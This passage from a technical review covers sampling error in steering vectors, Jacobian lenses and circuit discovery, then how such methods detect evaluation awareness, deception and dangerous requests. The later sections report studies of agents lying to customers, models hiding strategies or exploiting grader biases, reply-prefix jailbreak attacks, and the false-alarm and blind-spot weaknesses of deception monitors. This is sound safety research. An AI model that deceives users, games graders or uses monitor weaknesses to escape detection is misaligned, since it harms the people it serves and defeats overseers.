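| 3 | −4.8 | −17.3 |
| 5 | +3.2 | −9.0 |
| 21 | +2.1 | −13.8 |
| 89 | +3.7 | −8.4 |

Hao and colleagues take this as evidence that larger samples do less damage. That is clearly true between one sample and five, but there isn't much of a trend after that.

Part of the early damage may come from the vector's length rather than its direction. A mean over n pairs has a length of about |μ|·√(1 + r/n), because noise adds to the length. With r = 20, a vector from one pair is 4.6 times as long as μ, a vector from five pairs 2.2 times, and a vector from 89 pairs 1.1 times. The steering formula in the paper doesn't rescale the vectors, so the same coefficient would push the model much harder when the sample is small. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would show how much of the loss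 is due to noise in the direction, and it needs no extra prompts.

Hao and colleagues also tried the vectors on 540 questions meant to resemble real use, some of them open-ended. Steering made no obvious difference. Averaging over more multiple-choice questions is unlikely to help, since the vectors had already converged.

### Jacobian lenses: from ten texts to a thousand

The Jacobian lens seems to need even fewer prompts to perform well on average. When Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of 128-token sequences from 1 to 1,000, it beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as 10, and improved only modestly after that. But their scores are averages over many test prompts, so they can level off while individual readings are still changing.

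Early layers need more prompts than late ones. In an informal test on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, the error of the averaged matrix followed the 1/√n rate and was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20. At that rate, layer 4 would need about 16 times as many prompts to match layer 20's error. One likely reason is that a slope measured at layer 4 depends on many more context-dependent steps between that layer and the output. Similarly, the same-language refits by He and colleagues in Ministral-3-8B disagreed most at the earliest layer tested.

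A lens's broad geometry stabilizes with fewer prompts than its results for individual tokens. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, fitted a lens to the language layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, using 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts. For every pair of layers, they measured how similar the relationships among the token directions were. A single prompt was enough to show a broad division between early and late layers, and the pattern with 100 prompts closely resembled the one with 1,000. This helps locate such divisions, but the heatmaps were compared only by eye, and the comparison doesn't test whether the lens ranks the right word first. All the layers in a fit also share the same prompts, so their errors may be correlated, which could make neighbouring layers look more alike than they are.

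*JLD* gives numbers for its image lens, which keeps the 64 directions, out of 384, to which an image model's output is most sensitive. An overlap of 1 means two lenses keep the same 64-dimensional space, and two random 64-dimensional spaces would overlap by 0.17 on average.

| Images used for fitting | Overlap with the 100-image lens | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.877 | 0.913 |
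| 25 | 0.916 | 0.914 |
| 50 | 0.963 | 0.913 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.913 |

The space still changes between 10 and 50 images, but agreement with human ratings doesn't. Fitting on two separate halves of 50 images, twice each, gave overlaps of 0.935 to 0.963. These figures are somewhat inflated, like Braun's, because they compare each half with the full set that contains it. They also may not carry over to language models. *JLD* averages squared Jacobians, which cannot cancel, whereas an average of signed slopes can be small and hard to estimate even when every slope is large.

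Changing what the image lens measured mattered far more than changing the number of images. Computing the sensitivity of the next block instead of the final output lowered the overlap to 0.510. Similarly, tripling the number of fitting texts barely changed how often He and colleagues' English and Chinese lenses gave different results.

Extra precision also takes a lot of compute. He et al. estimate that fitting a lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 prompts instead of 100 would take ten times as long, or about 110 hours on their GPU. This would reduce the sampling error by a factor of about three. With the same compute, a researcher could fit ten 100-prompt lenses, each on a different kind of text, which would often be more informative.

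### A failure that more data did not fix

In an informal attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens on GPT-2, the lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the simpler logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. On GPT-2 small, it was also worse at predicting each of the next five tokens. The first fit used only 30 sequences, which might have been too few, but refitting on 150 barely changed the results.

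By the 1/√n rate, five times as much data should have cut the sampling error by more than half, so the results should have improved noticeably if that error had been the problem. Changing which positions went into the average did help. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each text improved the typical rank of the correct token in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937. Leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408, which was still far worse than the logit lens's result.

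The result doesn't refute Gurnee and colleagues, whose own lens also predicted the next token poorly. The GPT-2 attempt did not test whether the lens recovers unspoken concepts, which is its purpose. The losses on later tokens are harder to dismiss, because the lens averages over effects on future positions.

Separate tests on GPT-2 medium point to a problem with the average itself. Its strongest directions carried about ten times the weight of the part that passes straight through the residual stream, and they favoured grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J improved next-token prediction at every layer, and at layer 12 it made the Jacobian lens slightly better than the logit lens. Most of that improvement is unsurprising, because a large enough multiple turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens. Adding prompts would not reveal the problem, because a larger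 sample converges on the same unhelpful matrix.

### Ablations, attributions and circuits

Mean ablation is the least demanding of these methods. If the replacement is an average over n prompts, the expected squared gap between it and a component's real output is

Var(a) · (1 + 1/n)

With n = 1 this is resample ablation, and with n = 10 it is within 10% of the limit. Averaging over 75 examples, as Nur'aini and colleagues did, adds only 1.3% to the limit. But n is the number of prompts in each mean, so a researcher who computes a separate mean for every template and token position can easily end up with only a handful of prompts per mean.

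Expected gradients has two sources of noise, because each draw picks both a reference and a point on the path. In the toy network with x = 5, s = 1 and a fixed baseline of (0, 0), x's credit is 2.5, and sampling the point on the path gives it a standard deviation of 1.44 for one draw, or 0.14 for the average of 100 draws. Varying the reference adds more variance. For a fixed number of gradients, drawing a new reference for each one usually gives a more accurate average than taking many steps along a few paths, though it rules out checking completeness on each path.

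Circuits are much less stable than the scores used to select them. Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and searched for the circuit again each time, using EAP-IG and related methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections found in either one, so two circuits of equal size would have about 72% of their connections in common.

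Choosing which connections belong in a circuit can take far more prompts than estimating the score of any one connection. Méloux and colleagues found that a typical connection's score has a standard deviation of about half its mean, so an average over 100 prompts should be accurate to about 5%. But building a circuit means keeping the connections that score above a cutoff, and a large model has many connections with nearly equal scores. Suppose two connections have true scores of 1.00 and 1.02, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. With 100 prompts, their averages will be in the wrong order 39% of the time. Reducing that to about 2% takes 5,000 prompts. Méloux and colleagues also point out that the approximations in EAP-IG add further noise.

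A better estimator can get more out of the same prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a method called CEAP that changes how EAP-IG weights its slopes. Let a(k) be a component's activation at step k of K on the path from the corrupted prompt to the original, and let g(k) be the slope of the output with respect to that activation. The two scores are

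EAP-IG: [(a(K) − a(0))/K] · Σₖ g(k)

CEAP: Σₖ g(k) · [a(k+1) − a(k)]

with k running from 0 to K − 1. EAP-IG gives every slope the same weight, while CEAP weights each slope by how far the activation actually moved at that step. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of five steps and then stays there, and the slope is 2 in that step and 0 afterwards. EAP-IG gives a score of 0.4, but CEAP gives 2, which is how much the output really changed.

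Wu and colleagues drew four separate sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and compared the resulting circuits on GPT-2 and Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped across sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. They attribute this to CEAP ranking connections in a more principled way. They prove that CEAP correctly ranks the parts of a simple sum where EAP-IG can fail, but the proof doesn't cover how much circuits vary between prompt sets.

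They also found variation that larger samples don't remove. When they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups in GPT-2 small. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. An average over both groups is therefore a mixture that depends on how many prompts the researcher wrote from each template.

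This seems to conflict with Méloux and colleagues' finding that circuits from paraphrased datasets had 80% in common, but the two studies made different comparisons. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared averages over whole datasets. A paraphrase may also stay closer to the original than a different template does. In either case, averaging over a thousand prompts from one template gives a precise estimate for that template only.

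### Splitting the prompts in half

A researcher can measure sampling error directly, without knowing r or anything about the tails:

1. Shuffle the prompts and divide them into two equal halves, keeping all the tokens of a prompt together. If several prompts share a template or a source document, keep those together too.
2. Compute the steering vector, attribution, circuit or lens separately on each half.
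3. Compare the two results on whatever the paper will report, such as a direction, a list of words or the effect of an ablation.
4. Repeat with a few other random splits to see how much the comparison itself varies.

The halves are smaller than the full set, so they agree less well than two full-sized samples would. For directions, there is a simple correction. If the two halves have a cosine similarity of S, then

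similarity of each half with the true direction ≈ √S

similarity of the full-sample vector with the true direction ≈ √[2S/(1 + S)]

For example, suppose a researcher splits 100 pairs into two sets of 50 and the two vectors have a similarity of 0.80. Each half's vector then has a similarity of about 0.89 with the true direction, and the vector from all 100 pairs has a similarity of about 0.94. The same numbers give r = 50 × (1/0.80 − 1) = 12.5, so a similarity of 0.99 with the true direction would take about 600 pairs.

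For a matrix such as an average Jacobian, the typical error of the full average is half the distance between the averages computed from each half of the prompts. Distance is a better measure than cosine similarity unless the researcher first subtracts the identity term that all lenses share.

This method catches only errors that differ between the halves. Two halves of an English corpus will both give "London" as the word, and two runs of the same faulty code will give matching results.

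### Maps, words and interventions

How many prompts are needed also depends on which result has to be stable. A map of how the layers relate pools thousands of token directions, so much of the error in individual directions averages out. This is probably why Huang and Wang could see the broad pattern with only one prompt.

The top word in a reading depends on the gap between the two highest scores. If that gap equals its typical sampling error, a refit puts the two words in the wrong order about 16% of the time. With four times as many reference prompts, the figure falls to about 2%. The order therefore stabilizes quickly when one word is clearly ahead, but a large set of test prompts always contains some near-ties. Because of these, the share of test prompts whose top word changes between refits should fall only at about the 1/√n rate, where n is the number of reference prompts. For example,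 it would fall from 8% with 100 reference prompts to 4% with 400. Whether a word is in the top ten usually changes less between refits, although a word in tenth place can drop out because of the same sampling error.

Removing a concept requires a much more accurate direction than steering does. Adding a vector whose cosine with the true direction is 0.91 gives 91% of the intended push, which is good enough for most steering. But projecting out an estimated direction leaves a fraction r/(n + r) of the concept behind. With r = 20, that is 17% with 100 pairs and 4% with 500, and getting it down to 1% takes about 2,000 pairs.

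The test prompts are also a sample. If an ablation changes the answer on 15 of 30 prompts, its success rate is 50% with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, even if the direction is exact. Fitting the direction on another thousand texts would not reduce that uncertainty.

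## Using averaged maps on deception, jailbreak and evaluation prompts

Safety researchers often want to know whether a model has noticed a test, knows that its answer is untrue or has recognised a request as dangerous, even if it does not say so. The model's own words are an unreliable guide. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When the testers asked afterwards, version 4.6 identified evaluations more often than version 4.5 (45.5% against 12.5%), but it spontaneously mentioned being tested less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

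Researchers can use averaged maps to look for such recognition in the activations, but they usually fit these maps on text that contains few tests, lies or dangerous requests.

### Three different failures

A map fitted on ordinary text can fail on these prompts for three separate reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| What goes wrong | Typical symptom | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant computation is rare in the reference set and averages away | The expected word ranks low on exactly the prompts where it matters | Refitting on text in which the computation occurs |
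| Format, role or length shifts the activations | Harmless and harmful prompts in the new format all score high, or all score low | Comparing prompts only within one format |
| The alarm threshold comes from a different kind of text | Scores still rank prompts correctly, but the false-alarm rate is wrong | Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts from the new setting |

The toy switch that is on in 2% of corpus A illustrates the problem of rare computations. Format can also mislead. Suppose the lens score for "fake" averages 0 on web pages, and the chat template adds 3 to it in every conversation. The word will then rank high whether or not the model represents the conversation as a test. Length can have a similar effect, because the average for a lens fitted on 128-token passages includes no positions like those at the end of a long transcript.

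### Steering vectors on unfamiliar questions

The clearest failure is in the 2025 steering study by Hao and colleagues. They recorded activations just after the answer letter in multiple-choice questions. Moderate steering increased the target behaviour on held-out questions of the same kind.

The 540 questions modelled on real use covered nine behaviours, such as honesty and power-seeking. Half offered a choice between two options in ordinary prose, and half were open-ended. Llama 3 70B rated each answer for how strongly it showed the behaviour and for how coherent it was, and the answer's score was the product of the two ratings. These scores showed at most a faint upward trend at low steering strengths. In the reverse test, vectors made from a single pair of written descriptions also worked poorly on the multiple-choice questions, although somewhat better in the 70B model than in the 8B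 one.

Hao and colleagues conclude that steering is reliable only on the kind of text that produced the vector. That fits their results, but the cause is unclear because the format, subject matter and answer length all changed together. A vector recorded after an answer letter may represent having picked the power-seeking option more than it represents wanting power. The score multiplies the behaviour rating by coherence, so it could also hide a real effect. If steering raised the behaviour rating by 10% and lowered coherence by 10%, the score would fall by 1%.

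Steering can still work after a large change of format. Donnelly and colleagues found this with their model that adds a section sign (§) to its answer when it detects an evaluation. They built a vector from 16 pairs of short sentences, such as one saying the model is talking to a real user and another saying it is talking to an evaluator. The table shows how often the section sign appeared.

| Test prompts | No steering | Steered towards deployment | Steered towards evaluation | System prompt announces an evaluation |
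|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 40.8% | 94.3% |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 11.7% | 0.2% | 56.4% | 70.8% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 37.5% | 62.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The 16 pairs are very unlike HarmBench prompts, yet the vector raised the rate there eightfold. Simply telling the model about the evaluation worked much better. However, the researchers had tuned the layers and strength on other prompts, including some from WildChat.

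Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether different steering vectors stay interchangeable when the topic and genre change, and they report that the vectors do across diverse prompts. They did not test whether steering keeps working, and two vectors would also be interchangeable if neither had any effect. In one of their comparisons, two sentiment vectors for Llama had a cosine similarity of −0.54 and still gave nearly the same sentiment ratings. One simple explanation would be that neither vector changed the sentiment much.

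### Words for manipulation and for being tested

The best-known evidence that a generic map can still work comes from Anthropic's 2026 audits in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where Gurnee and colleagues used their generic lens to read models during alignment tests. The lens gave words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model was working out a strategy that it did not state in its output, and "panic" as an apparent emotional reaction. In some tests it gave "fake" and "fictional".

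They also examined two models trained to misbehave. For a model trained to exploit biases in the systems that grade it, the lens gave "reward" and "bias". For one that tends to write malicious code, it gave "secretly" and "trick". None of these readings required a lens fitted on examples of misconduct.

Striking examples show that the lens can produce such words, but not how often it misses them. The ablation result is stronger evidence because the intervention changed what the models did, whereas a list of words could be a by-product of something else. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the representations of being in a test, some models showed harmful tendencies that had previously been hidden.

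The same paper shows that "fictional" and "fake" are not specific to evaluations. The lens also gives "fictional" when a model plays a character other than Claude, and it can give "fake" when a model notices that a search result contains planted instructions. An auditor who counted these words would need to know how often they appear in harmless role-play.

### Predicting an unspoken label

Donnelly and colleagues provide the hardest test, because the section sign labels each response. They read activations at 11 positions and measured each method by its AUC, the probability that a response with the section sign scores higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best position was just before the model starts reasoning.

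| Test prompts | Lens, word list from Anthropic | Lens, extended word list | Probe from 16 sentence pairs | Probe from reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers (agent tasks with test cues) | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.443 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.485 | 0.661 |

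These figures explain why the researchers call every method unreliable. Even 0.717 overstates performance, because it is the best of 22 lens readouts and they needed the labels to pick it. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.717 means that a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about 6% of the marked responses.

The BBH figures need particular caution because a method can do well on this set by detecting the template. Every prompt in it begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and this opening word alone predicts the section sign with an AUC of 0.973.

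Still, the lens carries some signal. With the extended list, the score for evaluation words minus the score for deployment words beats chance on three of the four sets. Anthropic's list clearly beats chance only on WildChat and barely beats it on BBH. Both columns use the same lens and activations, so someone who had tried only Anthropic's list could have blamed the fitting corpus for weak results that came from the choice of words.

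The label may not closely match words about being evaluated. The section sign tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test-like questions (correlation 0.42), but not on those where it had suspected the user intended to evaluate it (−0.09). A model could recognise an exam question without representing anything close to "fake".

The two probes also differ in their reference prompts. The sentence-pair probe averages over sentences that announce an evaluation or a deployment. The other probe, which has the higher median AUC, averages over moments when the original model was about to mention a test in its reasoning. These moments are much closer to the state of interest. The sentence-pair probe's median AUC is below chance, even though it uses the same kind of direction that steered the model successfully. Pushing activations along a direction can change behaviour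 even if the direction does not track how the model naturally varies between prompts.

### False facts and denied refunds

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* gives cleaner evidence that a very small corpus can yield a signal. The study placed a false statement between tags in Qwen3-8B's system prompt and counted the words related to falsity in the lens's readings. It compared the original model with versions that had undergone synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles that treat a false fact as true. One version had learned to accept any fact placed between the tags.

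| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept any tagged fact | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept any tagged fact | True | 0.010 |

These readings are averages over layers 16 to 28 at the end of the tag. The true facts are a good control because they share the format and much of the subject matter. A lens fitted on 24 generic reasoning texts evidently separates true from false statements in the original model.

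The low figures for the trained models are harder to interpret, because fine-tuning might have made a model accept the fact or might have changed the activations so that the old lens no longer worked. The results held when the researchers fitted a separate lens to each trained model, which makes the second explanation less likely. But they fitted each new lens with the same recipe, so this check didn't test whether the choice of text affected the results.

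They also compared the readings with behaviour by telling the model twice that its answer was wrong. In a version with additional reinforcement learning, the model more often gave up facts with higher falsity readings, and the reading separated facts that it never held from the others with an AUC of 0.79. The version before reinforcement learning showed no such relationship (AUC 0.47), so its readings are of little use for judging individual facts.

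A false statement is deceptive only if the model knows it is false. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests for this knowledge in simulated customer-service agents. Before each conversation, the study checks that the model can correctly state what the customer is owed, then gives the model a business reason to deny it. Across 18 models, about a quarter of the scored conversations contained a lie, even though nobody had told the model to deceive.

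The study's lens experiment was a small, separate pilot with 16 paired scenarios and two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each scenario appeared once with honest framing and once with an instruction to deny that the customer was eligible. The researchers subtracted the lens score for "no" from the score for "yes" at three points: after the customer's record, after the question, and at the first token of the decision. The difference was similar under the two framings at the question. At the decision, it was lower under deceptive framing in both models.

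The drop at the decision is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model that has to deny eligibility is about to say something like "no", and the lens may just be picking up that answer. Qwen's scores at the question are more interesting because the lens distinguished eligible from ineligible customers before the model replied. The study calls the pilot exploratory and does not claim that the signal represents belief or causes the lie.

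### Dangerous requests and harmless look-alikes

Generic lenses have done best at recognising dangerous requests. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) fitted lenses on 100 pretraining-like prompts and applied them to 313 dangerous requests and 320 harmless ones that contain alarming vocabulary. The harmless requests are an important control, since a method that only reacts to violent words should fail on them. At the last position before the reply, the researchers counted how many of the lens's top 100 tokens were on a list of 170 words about refusal, risk and illegality, then summed the counts over all layers.

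| Model | AUC, dangerous against harmless | Harmful replies to dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 34.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 90.4% |

The first five models clearly separate the two sets, but the sets come from different benchmarks, so differences in style may explain part of the separation. The word list also includes only forms that appeared in these models' own lens readings.

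A high AUC doesn't guarantee a safe reply, as the model with extra safety training illustrates. (Part of its 34.5% may be a grading error. The model tends to call a request illegal and then offer an alternative, and Prosvirnin and colleagues suspect that the automatic grader mistakes this for help.)

Prosvirnin and colleagues take the low score in the last row to mean that the model barely distinguishes dangerous requests internally. But their word list mixes words for refusing with words for danger, so removing the refusal direction could lower the score even if the model still recognised the danger.

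*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) measures refusal and harmfulness separately, with a word list for each, during attacks that tamper with the beginning of a model's reply. These attacks lowered the refusal signal to the level seen on harmless prompts, while the harmfulness signal weakened but stayed above that level. The paper's defence measures both signals before the reply starts. If either is high enough, the defence restores the refusal signal whenever it later drops.

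The lens came from Gurnee and colleagues' public release, fitted on generic text. To make scores comparable, Yang and colleagues ran 500 harmless prompts with reference answers and expressed each score as a number of standard deviations above the harmless mean:

z = (score − harmless mean) / harmless standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation were computed separately for the position before the reply and for positions within it. This guards against part of the format problem, because activations at those two places differ even in harmless conversations.

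They then replaced the lens directions with alternatives. The table gives the percentage of attempts on one benchmark in which the more severe of two attacks succeeded.

| Directions used to restore refusal | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.4 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 90.7 |
| Random | 80.5 | 0.3 | 59.1 | 53.0 |
| Logit lens | 79.9 | 2.6 | 31.9 | 13.7 |
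| Harmful minus harmless prompts | 4.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 17.9 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

On Gemma, random directions worked almost perfectly, so the lens directions' success there is weak evidence for the lens. On the other three models, the lens directions did far better than random ones. They also did slightly better than the natural in-domain baseline, a difference of means built from harmful and harmless prompts. That comparison somewhat favors the lens method, which usually had several directions available per layer, while the baseline used only one.

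This is the best evidence that directions from generic text can be useful on dangerous prompts, because Yang and colleagues changed the activations and measured behaviour. But the defence also relies on 420 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, which they used to choose the three layers that determine whether it switches on.

### Where to set the alarm

A monitor needs a threshold, which an AUC doesn't assess because it measures only ranking. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B and set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception would trigger an alarm. At that threshold, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in the paper's tests, which included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on evaluations.

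The detection rate is impressive, but the 1% false positive rate applies only to ordinary chat. Harmless role-play, negotiation or fiction may score higher. If the scores on the calibration text follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean.

| Harmless prompts in the new setting | Share that trigger an alarm |
|---|---|
| Same distribution as the calibration text | 1% |
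| Mean higher by 1 standard deviation | 9% |
| Mean higher by 2 standard deviations | 37% |
| Same mean, twice the standard deviation | 12% |
| Mean lower by 1 standard deviation | 0.04% |

If the deceptive prompts shift by the same amount as the harmless ones, the AUC within the new setting stays the same in every row where only the mean moves, so reporting only AUC would hide the problem. The last row can also be dangerous, because a monitor that rarely raises false alarms may be missing most of the deception.

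False alarms matter most when the target is rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a monitor catches 95% of deceptive responses but also flags 1% of non-deceptive ones, about 9% of its alarms will be correct. If it flags 9% of non-deceptive responses, only about 1% of its alarms will be correct.

Yang and colleagues found a similar effect when they used one fixed target instead of a separate target for each request. The defence stopped about as many attacks as before, but Qwen3.5 4B refused 42.0% of one set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, up from 6.4%. Even the full defence, which was calibrated on harmless text, raised refusals on another set from 11.7% to 17.0%.

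Prosvirnin and colleagues also reject any universal cutoff for their AUC. They recommend setting a minimum for each application, based on an approved reference model, harmful prompts from the relevant domain and the level of risk the operator will accept.

### Varying how much the corpus discusses oversight

Each of these successes shows only that the fitting corpus was good enough for that task. The choice of corpus may still matter, because a lens that separates dangerous from harmless requests might do even better if fitted on other text, or might give different words for the same activations.

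The results are consistent with the rare-computation problem. Generic lenses did well on danger, refusal and falsehood, which are common in web text. The lens struggled with the point of view of an AI under test, which is presumably much rarer there. However, the studies used different models, word lists and labels, so this pattern is only suggestive.

A more direct test would be to fit lenses on corpora that differ in how often they discuss oversight, then read the same activations with each lens. This would apply to safety the method that He and colleagues used for languages.

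The toy network can illustrate what such an audit might find. Suppose the switch is on only in texts about oversight, the feature has strength 5 on the test prompt, and a competing word always scores 0.5. If texts about oversight make up 0%, 2% or 20% of the corpus, the feature's word scores 0, 0.1 or 1.0. It ranks below the competing word with the first two corpora and above it with the third, although the activation is the same in all three cases.

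An audit of this kind would also need harmless prompts, because a corpus full of text about oversight could raise the score of "evaluation" on every prompt, including recipes. The useful result would be a change in the gap between test prompts and ordinary ones. It would also help to keep the added texts close in format and length to the texts they replace, so that the audit doesn't vary format and length along with content.

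### Checks, in order

For a reading or intervention on unusual prompts, the following order deals with the map first, then the direction, and finally the alarm.

1. **Refit on in-domain prompts.** Fit one map on harmless texts in the same format as the test prompts, such as routine email-assistant transcripts, and another on transcripts that also contain the situation of interest. If the reading changes with the first map, format or role is a likely cause. If it changes only with the second, the relevant computation was probably too rare. Keep the test scenarios themselves out of both sets.
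2. **Compare with same-corpus refits.** Fit the original map again on new texts of the original kind, or on two halves of the corpus. The in-domain map has to differ from the original by more than these refits differ from one another.
3. **Rescore identical activations.** Save the activations once and apply every map to them, with the same model checkpoint, decoder and word list. Otherwise a different word list, as in Donnelly and colleagues' comparison, could pass for an effect of the corpus.
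4. **Test the direction causally.** Add or remove it on held-out prompts and measure behaviour. Include random directions of the same size, since these were enough to stop the attacks on Gemma, and a direction from a simpler method. Check harmless tasks as well. When Yang and colleagues removed the rule that switches their defence off for low-risk requests, Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 87% to 43%.
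5. **Recalibrate thresholds.** Use harmless prompts from the setting where the monitor will run, including role-play and alarming look-alikes if users will send them. If none of 300 independent harmless prompts triggers an alarm, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. Then measure how many harmful cases the new threshold catches.
6. **Report the corpus.** Give the source, language, format, number and length of the texts, any positions left out, and the checkpoint used for fitting. State roughly how many texts involve the behaviour under study, even if the answer is none, and list separately any prompts used to choose layers, words or thresholds.
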